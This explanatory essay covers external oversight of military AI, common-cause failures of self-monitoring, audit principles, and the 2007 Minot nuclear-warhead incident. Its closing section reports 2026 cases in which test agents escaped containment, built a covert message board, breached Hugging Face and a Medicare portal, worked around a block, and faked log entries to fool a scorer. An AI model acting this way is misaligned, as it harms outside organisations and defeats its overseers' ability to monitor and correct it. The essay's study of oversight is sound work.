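# Independent external oversight of military AI systems and the limits of self-monitoring

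## What self-monitoring can and cannot detect

Armed forces check their own artificial intelligence systems. Independent external oversight adds a check by somebody outside the chain of command who has access to the evidence as well as the reports. This second check is useful because a monitor that raises no alert may itself have failed, just as a silent smoke alarm may mean that there is no fire or that the battery is flat. The same fault can also cause a problem and disable the monitor meant to detect it, as when an electrical fire cuts the power to a mains-powered alarm.

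Military AI includes much more than weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 systems, based on public data from 2019 to 2024. Some are weapons, such as Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to select it. Others coordinate drone swarms, or are used at headquarters to support targeting, help with planning and summarize reports for commanders. Military AI also includes agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, running software and issuing commands, after a person has set the goal.

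Some failures of military AI systems are harder to detect than others. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle leaves a wreck that somebody may find, but a commander who follows poor advice from a planning tool may never learn that a better plan existed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues put undetected failure first in their table of risks and give two scenarios, without estimating how often either occurs. In one, a targeting model trained on forest data misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In the other, commanders defer to faulty planning advice.

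### Control, oversight and audit

Control is the ability to observe what a system does and to change or stop it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes control as a feedback loop, an idea from safety engineering. STAMP is a model of accidents, and STPA is the hazard analysis that goes with it. In the loop, a controller, who may be a person, acts on a process through an actuator. A sensor sends back information about what the process did, and the controller uses it to correct their own model of the process before acting again.

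A control loop can fail at any point, but operators notice some failures more easily than others. If the actuator fails on an armed drone, the drone flies on after the operator presses stop, and the operator knows at once that something is badly wrong. If the sensor link instead freezes and keeps showing the last good reading, the stop button still works, but the operator has no reason to press it. The second case is an undetected loss of control, in which those in charge can no longer observe or correct a system but believe they can. The US Air Force was in that state in 2007, when it lost track of six nuclear warheads without knowing it.

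Public definitions of loss of control tend not to depend on whether anyone has noticed the loss. Barrett and colleagues quote two such definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The International AI Safety Report also distinguishes active loss, where a system's behaviour undermines human control, from passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Passive loss is arguably harder to detect from inside, since every machine involved may be working as its designers intended.

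Monitoring is the part of control that consists of observing. Self-monitoring is checking done by the system or organisation being checked, or by a part that depends on it. Examples include a drone's fault log, a military unit's count of its own stores, and testing by a software company's in-house team. The proposed Control Quality Score is a running measure, from 0 to 1, of how much control humans have over a military AI agent, and it too raises the question of what its readings depend on.

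In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, terms often used interchangeably, by when they happen and at what level. Control acts on the system itself, before or during operation, to prevent a failure. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, get them repaired and give managers a reason to prevent the next one. For example, an officer who can abort a strike has control, while an inspector who reads the strike logs a week later has oversight.

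Oversight and control overlap. A team that attacks a system before deployment to find its weak points is performing oversight, but its findings prevent nothing until somebody with control acts on them. Manheim and Homewood state plainly that after-the-fact review cannot by itself prevent loss of control of an AI system, which limits what any outside body can promise. Such a body cannot replace a working stop button, though it may discover that the button has stopped working. A human at the console does not guarantee control either, because some systems run too fast for anyone to intervene, and in others the person is there to approve what the machine has already decided.

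The boundary between a system and its overseer depends partly on how people describe them. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can describe this as a machine with an overseer, or as one larger system that includes a person. The choice affects how they run the line, and it can be abused. An organisation can describe its inspector as external even though the inspector answers to its commander and reads its data. External oversight must therefore mean checking by a body that is outside the overseen organisation's chain of command and has its own access to evidence.

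An audit is one form of such checking. An auditor examines evidence against a stated standard and reports to someone other than the party examined. INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, gives the standard public account in *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019). It describes an audit as having at least three parties: a responsible party, such as a defence ministry, which runs what is being examined; an auditor; and intended users, such as a parliament, who rely on the report. Without those users, the audit becomes an internal review, which the commander who ordered it may read and set aside.

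INTOSAI also divides audits by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the responsible party measures itself and the auditor gathers evidence on whether the result is accurate. In direct reporting, the auditor does the measuring. All financial audits are attestation engagements, while performance audits normally use direct reporting. An auditor of a targeting system could test the records behind the army's stated error rate, or could draw a sample of past decisions and count the errors afresh. Testing the army's figure is cheaper, but it starts from what the army chose to count, so it may miss errors that nobody recorded as errors.

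Even a good audit cannot provide certainty. INTOSAI distinguishes reasonable assurance, where the auditor states that the subject meets the standard, from limited assurance, where the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. The value of limited assurance depends on what the auditor examined and whether a failure would have shown up there.

### Why a self-monitor misses the loss

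The burning house illustrates the most mechanical reason self-monitoring can fail, a common-cause failure, in which one fault or influence disables both a system and the monitor meant to catch its failure. Nuclear engineers have studied these failures for decades because a reactor's safety depends on spare pumps and generators not all failing together. The US nuclear regulator's handbook for assessing risk lists the usual links between such components: a common design or manufacturer, common maintenance, a common environment and similar conditions of use. It also describes a 1998 case at the Sequoyah plant, where the emergency feedwater system had pumps driven by electric motors and one driven by a steam turbine, so that a fault in one kind of drive would not disable them all. The packing that seals the pump shafts failed in both kinds of pump.

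An AI system and its monitor often share data, so a flaw in that data can affect both. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose makers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits the model more closely to the test site, so the test results keep improving while performance elsewhere can fall, even in places that the training covered. The test, which serves as the monitor here, can't detect this decline because it covers only the site that the weapon was tuned to.

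A self-monitor may also have an interest in favorable results. Manheim and Homewood write that firms have incentives to hide failures, "or at least not aggressively look for" them. Not looking is probably more common than hiding, and it is certainly harder to prove, because nobody falsifies anything and the test that might reveal a failure is just repeatedly put off. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. Auditors have rules against the same danger in their own work. The US government's auditing standards, issued by GAO, the audit office of Congress, name a "self-interest threat", the risk that a financial or other interest will sway an auditor's judgment.

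An AI system can have a stake in how its obedience is judged, even though it has no career to protect. Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which a system's goals differ from those its designer intended, and it complies with commands only when they support or don't interfere with its own goals. If such a system also writes the log that humans use to judge its obedience, the log comes from an interested party. The scenario is a prompt for hazard analysts, not an observed case.

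Practical drift is the gradual departure of daily practice from written procedure. It goes unnoticed because each step seems reasonable to those taking it. For example, a crew skips a check that has never found anything. New members learn the job without it, and after a few years the supervisor who inspects the work has never seen the check done. An inspection that compares this month's work with last month's will pass, because the check was already missing last month.

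Models can drift as well as people. Barrett and colleagues note that a method of control which was adequate at the start can become inadequate as the process under it changes, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI systems advising commanders may drift in ways operators cannot detect. The nasty case has both at once: staff adjust their expectations to what the model usually recommends, then judge the model against those expectations. An outsider who arrives with the original written standard has a fixed point to measure from. (The standard may itself be out of date, in which case the crew's version could be the better one, but at least somebody will have noticed the gap.)

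### What a clean report is worth

A small formula shows how much damage a shared cause does. Let p be the chance of losing control over some period, b the share of losses that also disable the monitor, and m the monitor's ordinary miss rate, meaning how often it overlooks a loss while in working order. When the cause of the loss disables the monitor, the loss goes undetected for certain. In the remaining share, 1 − b, it goes undetected only when the monitor happens to miss it. So:

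P(undetected loss) = p[b + (1 − b)m]

In this example, p is 0.01 and m is 0.05. These numbers, like those in all the worked examples that follow, are illustrative and do not come from any real system. If the monitor shares no cause of failure with the system, b is 0 and the chance of an undetected loss is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If a fifth of losses also disable the monitor, b is 0.2 and the chance is 0.0024, nearly five times as high.

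At b = 0.2, a monitor that never misses anything while it works would still leave a chance of 0.0020, an improvement of about a sixth. Halving b to 0.1 without changing the miss rate lowers the chance to 0.00145, an improvement of about two fifths. On these numbers, an organisation worried about its monitoring would do better to spend money on reducing b than on better sensors, though sensors are the natural purchase.

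The letter b resembles the "beta factor" in reactor safety. The NRC describes the beta-factor model as dividing a component's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, beta, in which the whole group of components fails together. Analysts of American plants have mostly moved to more detailed models that allow for partial failures, such as two pumps out of three, but the NRC still finds the simple model useful where data are limited. Only the model's structure applies here, because a weapon and its monitor are not similar components in the way two pumps are. The value of b would have to come from evidence about the particular system.

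Most people in charge of a system have a clean report and want to know how far to trust it. They can work this out with Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence. Suppose there is already some reason to worry, and the chance that control has been lost is 10% before the report comes in. Suppose also that when control is intact, the monitor gives a clean report 95% of the time and a false alarm the other 5%.

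Suppose that in 1,000 such situations, control is intact in 900 and lost in 100. The monitor gives a clean report in 855 of the 900 intact cases. With b = 0.2 and m = 0.05, it also gives a clean report in 24% of the losses, or 24 cases, so 24 of the 879 clean reports are false. For the person in charge, a clean report is therefore useful because it lowers the chance that control is lost from 10% to about 2.7%. But if the monitor gives a clean report in 90% of losses, 90 of the 945 clean reports are false, and the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

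| Chance of a clean report when control is lost | Chance that control is lost, after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 5% (no shared cause) | 0.6% |
| 24% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 10.5% |

At 95% the report is uninformative, because it comes equally often whether control is intact or lost. In the last row, the monitor goes dead with every loss of control, so it is always silent when control is lost. When control is intact, the monitor occasionally gives a false alarm, so its silence is very slight evidence that control has been lost.

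Suppose the person in charge is still uneasy about a 2.7% chance of loss and wants a second opinion. If they ask the same monitor again, a second clean report lowers the chance only to 2.4%, assuming that a disabled monitor stays disabled and that its other misses and false alarms come at random. A clean report from an outsider with the same miss and false alarm rates would instead lower it to about 0.15%, because the outsider shares no cause of failure with the system or its monitor.

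### Independence, and how outsiders fail too

It is hard to make an overseer's failures independent of those of the party it oversees, and putting the overseer in a separate building doesn't guarantee this. Independence means not relying on the overseen party for appointment, money, information, powers or expertise. National audit offices have long worked on the first four. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* sets out eight principles for supreme audit institutions (SAIs), the top audit offices of states. *8 Pillars of Independence*, from the Pacific association of these offices (PASAI), summarizes them.

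Appointment concerns who chooses the overseers and who can dismiss them. Under the declaration, they should have security of tenure and legal immunity in the normal course of their duties. Money concerns who sets the budget or pays the fee, so the declaration includes a principle of financial autonomy. Its most demanding requirement is unrestricted access to information. Several principles concern the overseers' powers, including a broad mandate, the right to report, the freedom to decide what a report contains and when it is published, and some means of following up recommendations.

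INTOSAI covers auditors' competence in a separate standard, not in its eight principles of independence. For AI oversight, expertise probably deserves equal rank with those principles. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight means little unless the overseer understands a system's inputs, its outputs, how its parts interact and how it responds to change. An outside body that has to borrow the manufacturer's engineers to read the manufacturer's logs still depends on the manufacturer for its understanding, even if the law protects its budget.

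A weakness in any of the five can make the outsider fail for the same reason as the party it oversees. This happens most easily with information. In the second-opinion example, the outsider could be honest, competent and well paid by somebody else, but still work from the monitor's own data feed. In the fifth of losses that disable the monitor, it would then see the same reassuring data as everyone else and give a clean report. The chance of loss would fall only to 2.4%, rather than 0.15%, as if the person in charge had asked the same monitor twice.

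Self-monitoring can also be a problem for auditors. *GAO Releases New Government Auditing Standards for 2024*, a notice from the US Government Publishing Office (GPO), lists among the threats to independence an audit organisation having prepared the original data that it now audits. The same problem arises when the overseen party prepares the data and the auditor cannot collect its own.

Reactor data suggest that separation weakens the link between failures without removing it. The NRC's preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 found that only about a tenth involved similar components in different reactor units. That count is limited because the database codes events unit by unit, and a proportion of pump failures cannot be used to estimate b for an AI system. The NRC also warns that components from different manufacturers may still share a design. Two oversight organisations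 with different names may likewise have hired from the same contractor, learned from the same manual and tested on the same data.

The people who best understand a military AI system usually work for the armed forces or for the company that built it. An overseer who avoids all contact with them may be free of their interests but may also lack their knowledge of the system. Manheim and Homewood distinguish between human reviewers who miss failures because they are fallible and those who miss them because they lack the understanding to recognise a given type of failure. More review helps with fallibility, since a second reader may catch what the first missed, but it does not help when all the reviewers lack the same understanding.

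## Six nuclear warheads nobody knew were missing

On 30 August 2007 a US Air Force B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its left wing. The crew believed that all twelve missiles on board were unarmed. Nobody at Minot noticed that the warheads were missing, and about 36 hours passed from when they left storage until somebody at Barksdale recognised them.

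The Air Force was retiring this type of missile and flying its stock to Barksdale on bombers, with six missiles on each pylon, the rack under a wing. Before a flight, staff at Minot replaced the warheads with inert payloads. They had already sent more than 200 missiles this way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight*.

Two official accounts explain most of what went wrong. The first, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* (2007), presents Major General Douglas Raaberg's investigation for Air Combat Command, which ran the bomb wings at both bases. It draws on interviews with more than seventy witnesses. The second, *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), came from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. The panel was outside the Air Force's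 chain of command but knew the service from within, because its chairman, Larry Welch, was a retired general and former Air Force chief of staff.

### Five checks and a phone call

The mistake began with scheduling. Minot's munitions squadron had decided to replace one of the two pylons due to fly with another whose parts were closer to expiry, and maintenance staff prepared the replacement. But supervisors worked from informal slides instead of the signed weekly schedule, and the slides for the week of the flight listed the original pylon, G2203, which still held its warheads. The same entry then appeared in the wing's printed schedule and on a whiteboard in the weapons-handling office.

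The first check was at the storage shelter. Armed and unarmed missiles look alike from outside, so before any other work began, the first two people to enter had to shine a flashlight through a small window in each missile and read the payload label. The Defense Science Board estimates that this takes about 45 minutes. On 29 August the team opened the shelter holding pylon G2203 at 8:49 a.m. and had the pylon outside by 9:12, which Raaberg thought was too soon for anyone to have checked the five pylons stored there. One sergeant testified that he had given the job to two colleagues, but one of them denied it.

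The driver of each tow vehicle should then have verified the payload before hooking up, but neither did. One admitted that his manual required the check, but said he was sure his load was a ferry package. He was right, because he was towing the other pylon, which had two paper signs marking it as ready for the ferry flight. G2203 had none. Surveillance cameras recorded the difference, but nobody on the team remarked on it.

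While the team was still at the shelters, the head of a maintenance bay phoned the deputy head of weapons handling to object that pylon G2203 had never been through her shop and wasn't ready. He couldn't find it on the schedule he checked, so he rang the team. A colleague told him that he had the wrong schedule and that their chief had written G2203 on the whiteboard. He found it there and on a second schedule, and let the move go ahead. But the chief had copied the whiteboard from notes on the faulty slides, so its match with the plan did not show that the plan was right. Raaberg had no doubt that the head of the bay would have stopped the operation if the deputy had called her back.

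The munitions control centre, which had to approve the move, had a database showing the status of every pylon. The entry for G2203 correctly listed nuclear warheads, but the controller gave permission without checking it. He testified that nobody had trained him to check, and his supervisor confirmed that he had never taught his controllers to do so.

At the aircraft, a crew spent about eight hours attaching the pylons. They confirmed that each missile was in its safe setting, as their manuals required, but an armed missile can be in its safe setting too. The crew chief should have verified the payloads before accepting the load, but according to the Defense Science Board this check also failed. The last check fell to the bomber's radar navigator, who was required to inspect all twelve missiles but looked at only one, on the right wing, where the unarmed missiles hung. (Early press reports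 said the navigator looked at six.) The navigator told Raaberg that crews were trained to do only a spot check. Leaders of the flying group testified that some squadron members believed spot checks had become a habit there.

Five people or teams should therefore have checked the payloads or the record of them. But their misses at Minot were far from independent. Each later check repeated the first, and the people responsible for it had reason to think that somebody had already done it. They also all believed, from the same schedule, that there was nothing nuclear to find. If the misses had been independent, and each check had missed an armed missile one time in ten, all five would have missed it once in 100,000 loads.

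The bomber sat overnight at Minot for 15 hours without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, then for another nine at Barksdale. A transport crew came to collect the missiles at 8:45 p.m. One airman noticed something odd, a supervisor examined the missiles, and by 10 p.m. the base knew they carried nuclear warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times, the public learned of the incident only because service members leaked the story to the *Military Times*.

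Air Force personnel found the error by following the Air Force's own procedure, which complicates the use of Minot as an argument for outside oversight. The crew did have some of an outsider's advantages. They belonged to a different wing, had taken no part in Minot's preparations, and checked the missiles rather than the paperwork. No outside inspector would have been on the tarmac that night, but outsiders could have discovered the state of Minot's checks in the years before.

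### Practical drift

The Air Force's summary listed five procedural errors and called the episode isolated. Lewis (2007) objected in *An "Isolated Incident"* that such accidents are rare but seldom isolated, since all organisations have them. *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of an earlier disaster by Scott Snook, an Army officer and scholar of organisations, had already set out a theory of how they happen.

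On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone monitored by an American radar plane, whose crew had tracked the helicopters earlier. Written rules barred aircraft from entering the zone before fighters had swept it, but Army helicopters had long gone in early. The helicopters were also on a different radio frequency from the fighters and used an identification code valid only outside the zone. The fighter pilots, who expected no friendly aircraft there, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters.

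Snook's explanation is practical drift. Planners write rules for the difficult case, in which many units must coordinate closely. On ordinary days the units barely affect one another and the rules seem cumbersome, so each unit drifts towards a version that suits its own work. Each also assumes the others still follow the written rules, which becomes dangerous on the rare day when the units do depend on one another.

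Much of this fits Minot. The Defense Science Board found that crews had once checked serial numbers and signed a form each time a bomber weapon changed hands. By 2007 they had stopped doing this for bomber weapons, though the practice survived for the warheads of land-based missiles. Placards and orange cones had once marked unarmed pylons, but Minot had replaced them with a sheet of paper. Tow crews had started hooking up during the first inspection, which saved time. Some crews no longer took "verify" on their checklists to mean a physical look. Raaberg's summary of the scheduling failure as "too much trust and no verification" also fits Snook's point about assumptions.

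Drift is an imperfect explanation, because it is supposed to be invisible to those involved, and at least one driver knew he was skipping a required step. On 25 June, two months before the flight, a two-person crew failed an unannounced test of how to open a shelter and check the missiles in it. The sergeant on that crew held the same role on 29 August. Raaberg concluded that individuals had failed in their duty and that some might deserve discipline. But the Defense Science Board interviewed other crews after the incident and found significant confusion about the same procedures, which is hard to attribute to a few careless people.

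Snook's theory also explains less about why supervisors in a single squadron, who met several times a week, let the written schedule lapse. The board attributed this to a lack of attention to nuclear work. In 1990, four-star generals ran commands devoted to nuclear forces, but by 2007 the most senior officers who focused on nuclear work daily were mostly colonels. B-52 and weapons-handling crews typically estimated that they spent between 5 and 20 percent of their time on nuclear work.

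### What the inspectors scored

Both bases had been inspected regularly. Since 1996 Minot had passed six nuclear surety inspections, which test whether a unit handles weapons safely and by the rules, and failed one, in 2003. It had also done well in all four of its readiness inspections, which test whether a unit can prepare its bombers for nuclear war. Barksdale's record was weaker, with failures in 2000 and 2005. Raaberg read the inspection reports and saw no clear sign that Minot had become lax.

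Welch's panel drew the opposite lesson about the inspections from the same record. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) points out that inspectors regularly examined how crews removed weapons from storage, towed them, loaded them and handed them to the aircrew. No surety inspector had questioned the informal change in how crews passed on custody. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations to Improve the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2009) records Senate testimony that earlier inspections had given no indication of the incident. This lack of warning is at least as good a reason to fault the inspections as to excuse the wings.

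The inspectors came from the wing's major command, so they were outside the wing but inside its chain of command. Every 18 months, a team of 65 to 80 people carried out a surety inspection lasting six to eight days. The Air Force set no formal qualifications for inspectors and had no course to train them. Every five years, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon agency outside the Air Force, sent its own team to inspect alongside them.

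Units could know the dates of some inspections well in advance. When Raaberg wrote in autumn 2007, Barksdale's next combined inspection was already scheduled for April 2008. A crew that has time to prepare can show that it knows the procedure, but not that it follows it on an ordinary day. Surety inspections put crews under no realistic time pressure, which matters when the main temptation is to save time. Readiness inspections applied that pressure, but the command stopped them from 1992 to 1996, then held them only every three years, and sometimes asked a wing to prepare as few as one aircraft. Welch told the Senate that their scope had narrowed until "they don't really demonstrate operational readiness", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

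The Minot incident should have made inspectors stricter, but the Air Force gave satisfactory ratings in 20 of its 21 inspections of nuclear units between September 2007 and April 2008. Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) took part and judged five units unsatisfactory, so the Air Force passed at least four units that DTRA would have failed. The Defense Science Board found that pass rate "somewhat incredible" even by Cold War standards.

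The disagreement had no effect, because only the Air Force team's report determined the rating. DTRA's reports did not go to the department's senior leaders for review either. DTRA's inspectors had the access and expertise to see what the Air Force's inspectors missed, or chose to pass, but lacked the power to act on it. In 1995, 1998 and 2006, outside expert panels had also warned that attention to nuclear weapons was declining, but the department carried out very few of their recommendations with lasting effect.

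The board proposed that DTRA stop running parallel inspections and instead assess the Air Force's inspection team during every surety inspection. DTRA would send its reports to the head of the Air Force and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. The board argued that outsiders should not take over the inspections, because the commander responsible for a unit's performance must also be responsible for inspecting it, and no external programme can replace a unit's knowledge of itself. It believed that if senior commanders learn about readiness mainly from inspectors, the system has already failed.

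### What changed, and the 2014 cheating case

The Air Force ordered inspections of its nuclear units, overseen by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and counted its whole stockpile, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force releases B-52 munitions transfer investigation results*. But the Pentagon did not discover until March 2008 that in 2006 it had sent nuclear-related missile parts to Taiwan, labelled as helicopter batteries.

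After the Taiwan discovery, Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked former defense secretary James Schlesinger to lead a further review. In September 2008 Schlesinger's task force found an "unambiguous, dramatic and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to its nuclear mission. It called for one command to take charge of the service's nuclear weapons. The Air Force created Global Strike Command, which began work in August 2009. New rules also banned storing armed and unarmed missiles together.

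The Department of Defense Inspector General reported that by the summer of 2009 the Air Force had closed 74 of 107 unclassified recommendations from three reviews of the Minot incident. The 74 included two that the Air Force had judged infeasible, one of them a proposal from Welch's panel to merge the service's technical nuclear organisations. The Air Force had also added no-notice inspections.

Inspection results became harsher for a time. Two missile wings failed surety inspections in late 2008, and two units at Kirtland Air Force Base failed in 2009. The failures may be the best sign that the reforms worked, since inspectors who pass nearly everyone provide little information. By 2011, however, Welch's panel was recommending fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*, which put the word "independent" in quotation marks when describing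 the panel. A later review by the panel called the nuclear forces "thoroughly professional, disciplined, committed to the mission", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*, though the Defense Science Board also listed "enduring issues".

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that 34 officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency test or known about the cheating. The number later rose above 90. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed to score 100. Air Force investigators found the cheating by chance during an inquiry into illegal drugs.

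The case shows that high scores could still mislead those in charge, this time because the people taking the test had a strong interest in the result. It is not a direct test of the reforms that followed Minot, which mostly concerned how bomber units stored, moved and inspected weapons, and no second unauthorised flight of nuclear warheads has become public. The case also shows a limit of the outside panel, whose first Minot report described the missile force as tightly focused on its mission. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force's nuclear unit* reported that Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel chose Welch in 2014 to help lead another review of the nuclear forces. Welch therefore had to consider, among other things, what his own panel had missed.

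## AI agents that acted outside their limits, and who noticed first

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, lost track of AI agents it believed were confined to a test environment, much as the Air Force had lost track of warheads at Minot that it believed were in storage. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the break-in about a week before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

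OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, then a way to access the internet, and went to Hugging Face for information about the test.

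According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's security team then cut off their access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement and knew that AI agents had carried it out, but did not know whose agents they were.

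The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own research servers. A day later, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and the connection became clear when they shared it. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

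### Breaches that took longer to find

On 18 June another OpenAI agent, researching public spending on medicines, had got into non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without anyone in the government noticing. The portal blocked some of the agent's requests and the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

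OpenAI learned of the breach of Australia's Medicare portal in August, during a review of its agents' activity begun partly because of Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. It sent the message to the agency's general email address, according to Kıbrıs Genç TV's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi*. Services Australia told the national cyber security centre on 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

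OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Albanese still objected to the delay and said an inquiry would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays within the Australian government too.

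Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the breaches back to April.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Developer knew | 20 July (9 days) | August (6 to 11 weeks) | Unclear |
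| Victim knew | By 13 July (2 days) | 10 September (12 weeks) | Unclear |
| Public knew | 16 July (5 days); OpenAI's role, 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (14 weeks) | 30 July (about 3 months or more) |

*Delays run from the first day of each breach.*

Being outside OpenAI helped Hugging Face notice its breach, but it did not help Services Australia. Hugging Face used AI to flag suspicious events in its security data, and its staff acted on the results. Services Australia's Medicare portal was an old system, and the government now wants to move its data elsewhere. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing records of its agents' actions, which it now had a reason to check.

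### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's own monitoring had detected problems before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

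A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a server that supplied them with software. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not realised that the message board existed or understood why it mattered.

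The worked example of a self-monitor counted how often a monitor misses a loss of control, but on 27 June the monitor caught the problem and people decided that it could wait. That decision may have been easier because these agents were supposed to behave like hackers, so suspicious activity had an innocent explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

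The 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own servers and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Less than three hours later, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. If they had used those credentials to disable the sensors, the same intrusion would have defeated both the containment and the monitor, a common-cause failure. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

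### What outside investigators could examine

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to analyse the incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published a joint report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

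The outside investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had an answer they could submit, but worried that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators could tell, it did not. A developer who thinks agents are after the answers will secure them but may leave the scorer exposed.

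A second disagreement concerns the records. OpenAI states that agents tried to manipulate the record of their actions but that, as far as it observed, none of these attempts affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they evaluated, in which agents had faked part of that record. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. The fakes were small, obvious tests intended to fool the scorer. The investigators saw no sign that agents were trying to fool people, but could not rule out having missed better fakes.

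OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators had no mandate to assess the safeguards, the earlier incidents in training, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. They could therefore study in detail what the agents had done, but not why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue after the June alert. That reason matters at least as much for oversight, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

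OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a second set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together held about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators tested the combined set by picking 100 messages at random and checking whether it included the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. They still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model that had done most of the attacking.

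Three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was far too little time to read them all, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The AI reviewers made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and one played down plainly deceptive behaviour by an agent under investigation. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. An outside review that relies on the model under investigation reintroduces some of the risk of shared failure that it was supposed to remove.

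METR took no fee, though OpenAI supplied free computing credits that the investigators value at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full independent investigation could take weeks or months.

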